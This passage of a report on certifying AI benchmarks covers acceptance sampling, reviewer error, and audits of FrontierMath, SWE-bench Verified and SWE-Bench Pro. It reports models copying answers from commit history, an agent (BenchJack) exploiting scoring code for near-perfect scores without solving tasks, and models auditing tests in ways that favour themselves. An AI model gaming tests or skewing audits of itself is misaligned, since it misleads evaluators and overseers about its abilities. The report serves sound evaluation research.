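- Measurement: the certifier draws 153 items at random. Two engineers who did not work on the benchmark independently decide whether each item is defective under a written definition, and a third settles disagreements.
- Threshold: fewer than 5% of the items in the batch may be defective.
- Rule: the batch passes if the engineers find no more than three defective items in the sample, and otherwise fails.

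The sample size and the number of defects allowed follow from the 5% limit. If 5% of the 500 items were defective, a random sample of 153 would contain about eight defective items on average, and three or fewer only about 2.6% of the time, so the rule would rarely pass a batch at or above the limit. A batch with 1% defective items would pass about 97% of the time. A smaller sample of 93 items with one defect allowed would protect users almost as well, but it would fail that good batch about 23% of the time, which would be expensive for the maker. SWE-Bench Pro, where OpenAI estimated that about 30% of tasks were broken, would have almost no chance of passing with either sample size.

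The certifier would have to defend its choice of a 5% limit. In SWE-bench Verified, the limit allows up to 24 defective items, or 4.8 percentage points, enough to reverse the order of two closely matched models. The definition of a defective item matters just as much. If the definition were "the prompt is ambiguous", reviewers would disagree in the way Bean and colleagues found theirs did. A more specific definition, such as "the hidden tests require a name that appears in neither the prompt nor the code", would catch pylint-4551, and two engineers applying it would nearly always give the same answer.

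Most current criteria reward effort, which is easier to document than results. For example, Scale AI developed DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions, in partnership with NIST's centre. FedScoop reports that experts curated the questions and that PhD-level evaluators reviewed them. This work would count towards BetterBench's criterion on involving domain experts regardless of how many errors the reviewers missed, whereas meeting a limit on defective items would depend on the errors that remained.

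The rest of the Network's advice is harder to turn into checkable requirements. A certifier could set a minimum number of items by specifying the smallest difference between two models that the benchmark must detect. But there is no agreed measure of variety, and contamination depends on training data that a certifier usually cannot see.

### Whether fixed standards age too quickly

Critics of fixed standards worry that committees can't write them as fast as models change, and there is some evidence for this. Reuel and colleagues note that models have reached the top of the scale on some benchmarks within months of release. BetterBench has no criterion for this saturation, so a benchmark could keep a good rating after it had stopped distinguishing between leading models. The NIST draft closed for comments in March 2026 and was still a draft as new models appeared through the autumn.

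Commenters on NIST's earlier outline for its zero draft on testing raised the same concern. Hugging Face, which hosts a large share of the world's open models and datasets, praised the agency in *2025 HF Comments on NIST TEVV RFI* (2025) for avoiding prescriptive methods in a fast-moving field. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) compares a general-purpose model with a program that looks for pneumonia in X-rays. Tests for the program are fairly easy to specify because it has narrow inputs and well-understood risks, whereas nobody can list in advance everything that a general-purpose model might do. The Forum speaks for large AI developers, which have an interest in flexible rules, but the comparison is sound. NIST has since moved further towards flexibility with another draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which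 helps organisations build assessments customised to their own needs. Such assessments are hard to certify against a common standard.

The objection is strongest against standards that prescribe a method or a particular set of items. A standard can specify the property an evaluation must have and leave the method open. For example, whichever models are on the market, an agent that does nothing should score zero on any benchmark of ability, and the answer key should be correct. The Princeton University researchers add that aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and industrial process control all arrived at the same four aspects of reliability: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. This suggests that the right properties can remain useful through several generations of technology. It is weaker evidence that numerical thresholds can, because aircraft designs change far more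 slowly than AI models do.

Standards can also change. The Princeton researchers quote NIST's promise to update its guidelines as the field advances, and the Biological Stain Commission changed its limits for azure B in 2025 without abandoning certification. A benchmark certificate would need to name the edition of the standard used. The Box Commons objects that the NIST draft treats evaluation as a single event, and asks for guidance on how often to repeat it and what should trigger a repeat.

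An evaluation can also become outdated for reasons unrelated to the standard. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil-rights group, tested whether language models steer homebuyers by race. In its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other organisations signed, the Alliance warns that an evaluation breaks if a company withdraws the model that serves as judge. It wants evaluators to document in advance how they would replace the judge. It also wants firmer rules, including mandatory checks for discrimination in high-stakes uses such as housing and lending. The signatories see a greater danger in guidance so flexible that an evaluator can follow all of it without testing for the harm that matters.

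The two sides may disagree less than they appear to. The Frontier Model Forum itself asked NIST to separate testing during development from testing for conformity assessment, and to set clear guidelines for the latter if the standard covered it. Developers could then keep changing their internal tests as models improved, while a certified benchmark would have to meet fixed requirements until the standard's next edition.

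## Checking a batch of test items for errors

Factories and their customers usually judge a large delivery by acceptance sampling, a method long in use. An inspector draws n items at random, counts the defective ones, and passes the batch if there are no more than c. For example, an inspector could draw 153 of the 500 items in SWE-bench Verified and allow up to three defective ones. The arithmetic is reliable if the inspector recognises defective items, but expert reviewers of AI benchmarks have often missed them.

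### How many items to check

The simplest sampling plan accepts a batch only if the sample contains no defective items. If 5% of a large batch is defective, each item drawn has a 95% chance of being sound, and the chance that all n are sound is 0.95ⁿ. For n = 59 this is 0.048. So if a certifier checks 59 random items and finds no defects, either fewer than 5% of the items in the batch are defective or the certifier had a lucky draw that happens less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call this 95% confidence that the defect rate is below 5%.

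The same reasoning gives the sample size for any other limit p:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

This comes to 29 items for a limit of 10%, 149 for 2% and 299 for 1%. A good approximation is 3 divided by the limit. The size of the batch hardly matters. For a limit of 5%, a certifier would need 56 clean items from a benchmark of 500 and 59 from a benchmark of 5,000, so large benchmarks take relatively little work to check.

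However, a plan that allows no defects can fail good benchmarks. A 500-item benchmark with five defective items, or 1%, would fail the 59-item check about 47% of the time, but would fail the 153-item check that allows three defects only about 3% of the time. Statisticians call the chance of passing a bad batch the consumer's risk and the chance of failing a good one the producer's risk. Lowering both requires a larger sample. A voluntary scheme needs to keep the producer's risk low, because few makers would pay for a check that fails good work half the time.

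### When reviewers make mistakes

Two numbers describe how well reviewers do. Their sensitivity is the share of defective items that they flag, and their false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that they flag by mistake. Together with the true defect rate, these determine what reviewers will report on average:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose that the reviewers of the clean sample of 59 never raise a false alarm but catch only 17% of defects, roughly the share that the early reviewers of one well-known mathematics benchmark seem to have caught. The sample still supports the claim that the observed defect rate is below 5%. But the observed rate is only 17% of the true rate, so the true rate could be as high as 0.05 / 0.17, or about 29%. To support the original claim that fewer than 5% of items are defective, these reviewers would have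 to find no defects in about 350 items.

False alarms make a benchmark look worse than it is. If 1% of items are defective, and reviewers catch 80% of defects but also flag 10% of sound items, they will report a defect rate of 10.7%. A sample of 59 would then contain about six flagged items, nearly all of them sound, and a good benchmark would almost certainly fail. The usual remedy is to have other people re-examine every flagged item. This removes false alarms but doesn't find missed defects, because nobody rechecks the items that reviewers passed.

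A certifier who knows both error rates can work backwards:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

For example, if reviewers with a sensitivity of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 5% flag 12% of a sample, the best estimate of the true defect rate is 10%. If the sensitivity equals the false-alarm rate, reviewers flag sound and defective items equally often, so the formula divides by zero and the defect rate can't be estimated from a sample of any size.

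Certifiers could measure reviewers' sensitivity by secretly planting known defects in the sample. If the reviewers catch 24 of 30, their sensitivity is probably near 80%, but with so few trials it could plausibly be as low as 61%. A cautious certifier would use the lower figure and ask for a clean sample of about 97 items instead of 59. Even this would be somewhat optimistic, because most planted defects would be ones that past audits had managed to find, such as the unmentioned function name in pylint-4551.

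### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI built with funding from OpenAI. A typical problem takes a specialist hours, and the hardest take days. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and a script compares the answer with the key. Tiers 1 to 3 originally held 300 problems, and Tier 4, added later, held 50 harder ones.

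Expert mathematicians reviewed every FrontierMath problem for correctness and ambiguity before release. Epoch AI then had a random subsample reviewed again, which few benchmark makers do. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that about 1 problem in 20 needed correction and that other major machine-learning benchmarks have similar error rates. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) estimated the original release's error rate at 7%. Epoch AI staff knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems, but assumed a 10% error rate to be safe.

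In 2026 Epoch AI reviewed the benchmark again with the help of AI models. On 11 May it reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Staff thought most of the flags were correct and planned a thorough human review. Epoch AI released the corrected version on 12 June. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed five from Tiers 1 to 3 and seven from Tier 4. In total, it corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems, or 42%, leaving 338. This is a larger share than the AI review had flagged in May, so the human review did more than remove false alarms.

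Dividing the early estimate of 7% by the later 42% gives a sensitivity of about 17% for the early review. This figure is rough because the two reviews may have defined errors differently and the early estimate predates Tier 4. However, no plausible adjustment closes the gap. Even if the early reviewers had found errors in 10% of problems, they would have caught fewer than a quarter of those that Epoch AI later corrected or removed.

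The early sample was random, as it should have been, so the fault lay with the reviewing. Reviewers probably missed errors partly because checking a proof by reading it is much easier than solving the problem afresh, and a reader tends to repeat the author's mistakes. The errors were also hard to spot, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes them as "small but critical". Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a few that the maintainers had fixed in January. In one Tier 4 problem the grader was wrong, and regrading the old answers gave credit to five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. In one of the public sample problems the statement was wrong, and the grader had marked down several models that solved the problem exactly as written.

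The low estimate of errors also led Epoch AI to misjudge the models' abilities. In October 2025 its researchers found that 57% of the problems had been solved by some model on at least one run, and guessed that endless repetition would raise this to less than 70%. They attributed 10 of the remaining 30 points to errors in the benchmark and concluded that about 20% of the problems were likely out of reach for the models of the time. The audit later found errors in 42% of problems, more than the 30 points they had expected to remain unsolved. Some of the flawed problems must have been ones that models could solve, so it is unclear how many problems were truly out of reach, but many that seemed too hard may have gone unsolved because of errors in the answer key.

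### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified had stronger reviewers but a much less representative sample. Scores on the benchmark had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. It ran its o3 model on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not consistently solve. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team re-checked every problem they reported.

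Reviewers judged 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) materially flawed. In 49 of these, the tests required implementation details that the prompt did not mention, as in pylint-4551. In 26, the tests checked for functionality that the prompt left out, as in sympy-18199. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

The 59% defect rate applies only to the tasks the auditors examined, all of which a strong model kept failing. Such tasks are more likely to be defective, so the figure can't be extended to the whole benchmark. At least 16.4% of the benchmark (82 of 500 tasks) is defective, even if the 362 tasks the auditors did not examine are all sound.

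Those 362 tasks are probably better in one respect, since o3 could pass them reliably, so their tests accept at least one solution. Some tests may still accept wrong solutions, and checking a random sample of about 59 of the tasks would have shown whether that problem was large.

The audit also gives some idea of how much the original check missed, since the three experts who checked each candidate task in 2024 were looking for the same kinds of fault. If each expert had a 50% chance of catching a defect and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would miss only one defect in eight. But reviewers' mistakes are often related. Three people who read a complaint next to its published repair can all come to see that repair as obvious, and overlook that a programmer who hasn't seen it might choose a different name. By 2026 the auditors could also look at models' attempts at the tasks, and a defect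 is much easier to notice when a working repair fails the tests.

### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement and later audited its 731 public tasks. An automated filter first checked each task's instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two separate ways.

In one review, AI agents investigated each task with access to the project's code and environment, so they could run the tests and look at how models had failed. A researcher then read the summaries from several independent passes and made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other review, five engineers trained in the benchmark's goals and the types of defect examined each flagged task. They formed their own view from the prompt, the tests and the reference solution before seeing the filter's analysis,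 and judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

In one of the published examples, code must turn entries in a table of contents into lines of text. The prompt specifies the format down to the spacing, and its example begins with one space before a vertical bar, but the hidden test requires two. A model that follows the prompt exactly therefore fails. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* identifies the project as OpenLibrary.

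This example also helps explain why reviewers miss defects. The prompt and the test both look careful, and the fault shows up only when a reviewer compares them character by character. A certifier could catch this type of defect automatically by running the prompt's own examples through the hidden tests. Other types need judgement. For example, when a prompt leaves something out, a reviewer has to decide whether a competent programmer could have worked it out from the surrounding code.

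The two reviews disagreed most about tests that check too little. This was the engineers' most common choice of fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, or roughly 69 tasks, against 4.1%, or roughly 30 tasks, in the agent-assisted review. OpenAI regards the agent-assisted count as conservative. If the engineers were right, the agent-assisted review caught at most 200 of 249 broken tasks, a sensitivity of no more than 80% even among tasks that the filter had already flagged. But the agents could study the project's code and conventions, which often resolve an apparent ambiguity, so some of the extra tasks that the engineers marked as broken may have been fair. The true number of broken tasks among the 286 probably lies between the two counts.

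There is more doubt about the other 445 tasks, which the engineers did not review. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a test that accepts incomplete work produces few failures. If even 5% of the 445 are defective, that adds about 22 tasks and raises the engineers' total to 37% of the benchmark. At 10%, the total would be about 40%. If the same engineers had checked a random sample of 59 of these tasks and found no defects, that would have put a limit on the number the filter missed. The check would have taken about a fifth of the effort they spent reviewing the flagged tasks.

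| Benchmark | Tasks reviewed in depth | Reviewers | Judged defective | What this supports for the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | All 350, in an AI-assisted review with human review | Epoch AI's own staff and reviewers | 147 | About 42% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, those that o3 often failed | At least six engineers per task, then a second team | 82 | At least 16% |
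| SWE-Bench Pro | 286 of 731, those that a filter flagged | AI agents and a researcher; separately, five engineers per task | 200 or 249 | 27 to 34%, plus any defects among the other 445 |

### What defective items do to scores

A benchmark score mixes two pass rates, one on sound items and one on defective items. If d is the share of defective items,

score = (1 − d) × pass rate on sound items + d × pass rate on defective items

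On SWE-Bench Pro, the best models' pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 points of that 80.3% must have come from broken tasks. The minimum is about 8 points using the agent-assisted count of broken tasks and about 14 using the engineers' count.

A model can pass a broken task if the tests check too little and accept an incomplete repair, if it guesses an unstated detail from the surrounding code, or if it has already seen the answer. According to The Decoder, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June because some models had copied solutions from the project's commit history (its record of past changes).

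The same equation gives the range of possible pass rates on the sound tasks. A model that passed 80.3% of all tasks could have passed anywhere from 72% of the sound ones, if it also passed every broken task, to all of them. For a model that passed 23.3% overall, the range is zero to 33%. The better model's pass rate on the sound tasks must therefore be at least 38 percentage points higher. Broken tasks make it hard to say how good the best models are on this benchmark, but they can't explain most of the improvement. Copying could explain some of it.

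Defective items also distort comparisons between models. If two models do equally well on the defective items, a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 7 when 30% of the items are defective. If they do differently on those items, their order can flip. With the same share of defective items, a model that passes 90% of the sound items and 20% of the defective ones scores 69% overall, while a model that passes 84% and 50% scores 74%, even though the first is better at the intended task.

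FrontierMath looks like a case of dilution. Epoch AI reports that scores rose across the board on the corrected version while the rankings stayed similar. The increase could be large. On the old Tier 4, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting scored 17%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page gives 32% on the corrected Tier 4, but it doesn't list the reasoning setting, so the two scores may not be directly comparable. If a model could never pass a defective problem, correcting the 38% of Tier 4 that was defective would raise a score of 17% to about 27%. The tier has about 40 private problems, so noise could easily account for the difference between 27% and 32%.

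Scores from before and after a correction are not comparable. When it released GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported 51.7% on FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3, which Epoch AI had not yet corrected. In June Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on the corrected tiers. An unknown part of that 35-point difference came from the repairs. The corrected Tier 4 offers a fairer comparison. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives 88% for Fable 5 and about 75% for GPT-5.5, both on Epoch AI's standard scaffold. If a certificate identified the batch of items it covered, readers would be less likely to compare scores from different versions.

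After Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with a test called DeepSWE in its index, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code, which had 73. GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests in the index. DeepSWE is a different test, not a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro, so the change in ranking may partly reflect what the new test measures.

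### What to settle before drawing the sample

An acceptance rule has to be complete before anyone looks at an item, because the people involved will have an interest in the outcome and could otherwise choose the count that gives the result they want. For example, under a very lenient rule that failed any benchmark with more than 30% broken tasks, SWE-Bench Pro would pass on the agent-assisted count and fail on the engineers' count, based on the same 286 flagged tasks.

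The review rule should state the number of reviewers, how they settle disagreements, what qualifications they need, and how the certifier will measure their sensitivity. For hard mathematics, a qualified reviewer can solve the problem without the author's solution, and such reviewers are expensive. OpenAI's practice of having engineers form a view before they see the automated analysis is worth copying, since otherwise their view tends to follow the analysis.

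A certifier also needs a rule for turning reviewers' votes into a verdict on each item. OpenAI says that "not broken" was not the most common human label for any of the 286 flagged tasks, yet the engineers' total of broken tasks was 249. The other 37 presumably did not meet some standard of agreement or severity. A certifier would have to publish its standard, because in a sample of 59 with no defects allowed, a single borderline item can decide the result.

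A typing error that changes nobody's score should not count as a defect, but a wrong answer key should, and so should a test that accepts incomplete work, even though makers and developers are less likely to complain about it. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba et al., 2026) shows how a narrow definition can leave errors behind after a laborious check. A mathematician checked all 4,428 problems in Omni-MATH, a collection of competition problems, twice for statements that were unreadable, impossible to solve as given or unsuitable for automatic marking. The team edited 647 problems and set aside 247, including 61 that depended on an image.

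They did not check the reference answers. They later examined 100 cases in which two automated judges disagreed about an answer from GPT-5, and found that 14 involved errors in the dataset. In 11 of these the reference answer was wrong or incomplete, and in three the problem was badly posed. One problem is to find all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer lists four pairs, but 9 and 2 also work, since 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave a general description that covers every pair, but the judge that followed its instructions to trust the reference answer marked GPT-5 wrong.

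The three badly posed problems had passed both readings, and Ballon and colleagues say the ambiguity became clear only when someone tried to solve them. The 14% is not a defect rate for Omni-MATH as a whole, because it comes from cases where judges disagreed, which is where one would expect to find bad answer keys. But a certificate that said only that an expert had checked every problem twice would have misled users about the answers.

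**How to draw the sample.** The maker should first freeze the batch and publish its checksum. The certifier, not the maker, should then draw items at random from the whole batch, including items that every model passes. Auditors who want to find and repair as many defects as possible are right to start with suspicious items, as OpenAI did, but they also need a random sample to estimate the defect rate. If people quote scores for parts of a benchmark separately, each part needs its own sample. FrontierMath's Tier 4 had only 50 problems, so a certifier would have had to check 31 and find no defects to support a 5% limit on the defect rate, and could reasonably have checked all 50 instead.

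**The threshold and what happens after a fail.** The rule should give n and c, the sensitivity it assumes, and the consequences of each result. A maker whose batch fails must not be able to ask for another draw from it. With the 59-item plan, a batch in which 5% of items are defective has about a 5% chance of passing each time, so ten attempts would give it about a 40% chance of passing at least once. Removing only the defective items found in the sample wouldn't help much, because the unsampled items would be unchanged.

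When a batch fails, reviewers should check every item, and then people who did not make the corrections should check a fresh random sample of the corrected version. Epoch AI's changelog for the corrected FrontierMath records the full review but not the follow-up sample. There is indirect evidence that the corrections to Tier 4 were sound. Epoch AI now lists a best score of 100% on that tier. Because the designers built the problems so that a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right, a perfect score means the answer keys are very probably correct. This evidence is weaker if similar models helped write the corrections, and it came only after the tier had stopped distinguishing between the strongest models.

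## Using AI models to audit benchmarks

An expert may need hours to check one hard item, while an AI model can read an item and its scoring code for less than a dollar. OpenAI and Epoch AI used AI models this way when they audited SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath. Several research teams have since built general tools for auditing benchmarks. These tools find defects that experts missed, but they also flag many issues that don't affect anyone's score.

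### How BenchGuard works

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, present BenchGuard, which audits benchmarks in which a model carries out a task and a script or judge checks the output. For each task it takes four inputs:

- the instruction that the model receives
- the reference solution, a program that completes the task
- the scoring script
- the environment, meaning the software packages, files and settings available during the test

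BenchGuard mainly looks for contradictions between the parts of a benchmark task, such as its instructions, reference solution and scoring script. In one task from ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific data analysis, the instructions are to analyse ecg_1000hz.csv, but the reference solution reads a different file. Another task requires a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the scoring script checks for drug names such as "Foscarnet". A reviewer would have to compare the parts to notice either error.

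BenchGuard puts all four inputs into a single prompt, which takes a language model through six phases:

1. Work out what output the task requires.
2. Trace the reference solution line by line and compare it with the instruction.
3. Check that the scoring script measures what the instruction asks for and accepts every valid form of answer.
4. Look for missing or contradictory information in the instruction, ignoring anything that a test-taker could learn by opening the files.
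5. Look for missing packages, wrong file paths and similar faults in the environment.
6. Merge complaints that a single repair would fix, split those that contain two separate faults, and write the report.

Deterministic checks, which use ordinary code and no language model, run alongside the prompt. The paper doesn't list them, but the team has published its code.

Each finding falls into one of four categories: errors in the reference solution, the scoring, the instruction or the environment. When a fault could belong to either the instruction or the reference solution, BenchGuard prompts the model to choose the instruction, so counts by category partly reflect this rule. The model also estimates the probability that the defect is real. BenchGuard labels a finding "confirmed" at 0.8 or above, "likely" from 0.55 and "possible" from 0.3, and drops anything lower. "Confirmed" is a poor name,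 because no person has confirmed the finding yet, and Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities are uncalibrated. An expert then reads the cited lines and decides whether the defect is real. Tu and colleagues also recommend that a person approve every repair.

### What BenchGuard found and what it missed

BenchGuard's audit of ScienceAgentBench, a 102-task benchmark that nine subject-matter experts had helped to validate, found 12 defects that the benchmark's makers later confirmed. This is good evidence that the tool finds real defects, but it does not show how many the tool missed, because the 12 came from the audit itself. Tu and colleagues report that, of five models working alone, Claude Opus 4.6 exactly matched ten of the 12, and each of the others matched seven.

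BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, allows a fairer estimate. Experts had re-reviewed 50 of its tasks without BenchGuard and revised 17, and Tu and colleagues divided these revisions into 24 issues. The five models together found 20 of the 24 (83.3%), and the best single model found 13. The audit took less than 12 minutes and cost $14.38.

The 83.3% recovery rate depends on which model does the matching. A language model decided whether each finding described the same fault as an expert's revision. When Tu and colleagues repeated the matching with two other models, the total fell to 19 and 17 of 24, so the recovery rate is between 71% and 83%. Several members of the team work at Phylo, the company that published the re-reviewed tasks, and may share its experts' view of what counts as a defect. The auditing models date from early 2026, and stronger ones would probably find more defects.

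Nobody has measured BenchGuard's rate of false alarms. Tu and colleagues report how many findings matched an expert's revision, but an unmatched finding could be a real defect that the experts overlooked. The five models produced 383 findings on the 50 tasks, counting duplicates, and 272 of these did not match any revision even partly. The team sorted the 272 by hand in under an hour:

| Type of unmatched finding | Number |
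|---|---|
| Complaints about scoring that showed no harm to any score | 112 |
| Objections to defensible scientific choices | 48 |
| Requests for information that the test already supplied | 44 |
| Valid clarifications that would not affect scores | 44 |
| Strong signs of a real contradiction | 24 |

About two thirds of all findings therefore gave no reason to doubt a score. A certifier who counted raw findings as defects would fail almost any benchmark.

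The 24 strong findings came from five tasks, all of which the experts had left unchanged. One task is to find all the genes that meet a condition, but its reference solution silently drops two samples before counting the genes. If all five tasks are defective, the experts caught 17 of 22 defective tasks, a sensitivity of 77%. Tu and colleagues call the findings only possible inconsistencies, and the people who built the tool also sorted the findings.

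### Other ways to use models

In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) applied a similar tool, Auto Benchmark Audit, to 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The tool runs Claude Opus 4.7 as an agent that can open files and run commands, at an average cost of about $0.60 per task. It flagged major issues in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was 13.2% for mathematics benchmarks and 42.2% for safety and alignment benchmarks.

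These percentages are based on the tool's flags, not confirmed defects. Reviewers checked 56 of the major issues by hand, drawn from 12 widely used benchmarks, and fully agreed with 73% of them. None of the 12 tests safety, so the 42.2% figure for safety benchmarks has not been checked by hand. In three of the 22 safety benchmarks, the tool flagged more than 95% of the tasks. One fault may affect a whole benchmark, or the tool's criteria may not suit that kind of test.

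The tool also misses many flawed tasks. It flagged pylint-4551 and sympy-18199, the two that OpenAI had described. But when it read only the task files, it found major issues in just 21 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI's engineers judged 82 defective. Even if all 21 were among the 82, it would have caught only about a quarter of them. Adding the 36 tasks with minor issues would raise that to at most 70%. The tool finds more when it can also read records of models' earlier attempts, but then it might just flag whatever a model failed. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues tested for this and found that the model had passed many of the flagged tasks.

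*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) relied mainly on human experts, assisted by models, to check all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. In the first stage, outside experts reviewed each question and answer, several models attempted each question eight times, and internal experts weighed the evidence. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. In the second stage, two teams of experts independently proposed repairs to the flawed questions, models suggested others, and internal experts chose the final version, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 were labeled "uncertain" because the experts disagreed or lacked the specialist knowledge to settle them. A certifier should also use this third category, since a forced choice between sound and defective would have hidden the uncertainty about more than a quarter of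 the benchmark.

The figure of 1,143 out of 2,500 overstates the share of defective questions, because some revisions changed only the explanation accompanying an answer, which does not affect scores. Models scored about 8 to 12 percentage points higher on HLE-Verified as a whole than on the original benchmark. Zhai and colleagues also found that models' confidence tracked their accuracy better after the revisions, and they take this as evidence that the revisions were right. This evidence is weak, because if the experts gave too much weight to the models' answers, scores would rise and confidence would track accuracy better even where the models were wrong.

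A third approach is to look for scoring code that a model could exploit to get credit without doing the task. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, in which an AI agent searches for such weaknesses and then tests them. It found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. False alarms are much less of a problem with this approach, at least for the flaws that the agent manages to exploit, because nobody has to judge whether a complaint is fair when the exploit's effect on the score can be measured.

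A second agent then repaired the flaws, and BenchJack tried again. On four benchmarks, the share of exploitable tasks fell below 10% within three rounds, and on two of these it reached zero, though a stronger agent might still find exploits that BenchJack missed. On others, including SWE-bench Verified, one round of repairs left most tasks exploitable because the weakness was in the benchmarks' basic design. BenchJack also would not detect a wrong answer key that no one can exploit, so a certifier would need tools that find errors as well as tools that find exploits.

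### When the audit is at fault

Software that audits a benchmark can have bugs of its own, and they may leave no trace in the results. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, studied this in their own code. Their audits did not use AI reviewers. They edited a benchmark's questions and measured how the score responded. If an edit changes the meaning of a question, the score should usually move, and if it changes only the format or wording, the score should stay about the same. The audit's main result was a ratio:

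ratio = change in score after edits to meaning / change in score after edits to format or wording

The bottom line uses whichever of the two changes is larger, and never less than 0.01. A ratio well above 1 suggests that the benchmark responds to meaning more than to presentation. The team applied the method to five safety benchmarks and two small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and ran into five kinds of failure:

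| Failure | What happened |
|---|---|
| Edits that have no effect | Changes to the answer labels never reached the scoring code for two benchmarks, so the scores seemed perfectly stable |
| Answers that the code cannot read | The code could read only 44% of Qwen's answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and marked the rest wrong |
| Scoring that departs from the benchmark's own method | Mistral's 99% on CrowS-Pairs, a test of social bias, looked like near-perfect fairness but meant that it almost always preferred the stereotyped sentence |
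| Statistics that separate an item from its edited version | The margin of error no longer described the change in each item's score |
| A ratio that does not suit the benchmark | BBQ, another bias test, swaps one social group for another, which a fair model should ignore, so a ratio of zero could mean either a broken test or a fair model |

The first four are faults in the software or statistics, and the last is a mistake of interpretation, which no change to the code would fix. Li and colleagues also introduced a bug while repairing another. Their new scoring code for ToxiGen, a test of hate-speech detection, searched the model's 50 most likely next words for two particular words and usually found neither. The code then gave the same answer for nearly every item, so changing the format or wording had no effect on the score.

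They propose a gate of six checks that a result must pass before anyone relies on it:

1. At least 80% of the edits reach the scoring code, and the code can read at least 95% of the answers.
2. The model's score before any edits is clearly better than guessing.
3. Edits to format or wording move the score by at least 0.02, since otherwise the ratio divides by almost nothing.
4. The statistics keep each item together with its edited versions.
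5. The audit states whether a good model's answers should change or stay the same.
6. After every repair to the scoring code, someone inspects its output for each model and benchmark and adds a test that would have caught the bug.

A result is "confirmatory" if it passes all six checks. None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark did. Three were ineligible, three relied on unvalidated scoring, two failed one of the numerical checks, and two were only "exploratory". However, none could have passed, because the team had proposed the last two checks but not fully implemented them. The lack of passes is therefore not evidence about the quality of the benchmarks. Seven of the ten verdicts changed after the team repaired its code, which is more informative because the earlier verdicts had looked just as plausible.

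The study covers two models and one team's code, and Li and colleagues say their list of failures is incomplete. Still, audits by AI reviewers could go wrong in a similar way. If a tool loaded the wrong scoring script or cut off a long file, the reviewer might report no defects in a flawed benchmark. A certifier could guard against this by planting known defects, as it would for human reviewers. Li and colleagues also ask auditors to publish a log of every bug they found in their own work, including the wrong number each bug produced and how much that number changed after the fix.

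### Whether a model should audit tests that will grade it

Most of these audits used models that are scored on the same benchmarks. Auto Benchmark Audit used Claude Opus 4.7 and took some of its benchmarks from that model's release announcement. Alibaba, whose Qwen team builds language models, produced HLE-Verified and then published Qwen's scores on it.

A model's audit of a benchmark can unintentionally favour that model. The model may flag items as broken because it failed them, and miss wrong answer keys that match its own mistakes. Removing the flagged items would then raise its score more than other models' scores.

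There is some evidence that models favour themselves when they judge work. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), a study of machine translation, models both wrote and scored the tests, and each ranked itself higher than the other models ranked it. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites research in which judges preferred the output of related models, and concludes that agreement between a judge and the model it grades is not independent verification.

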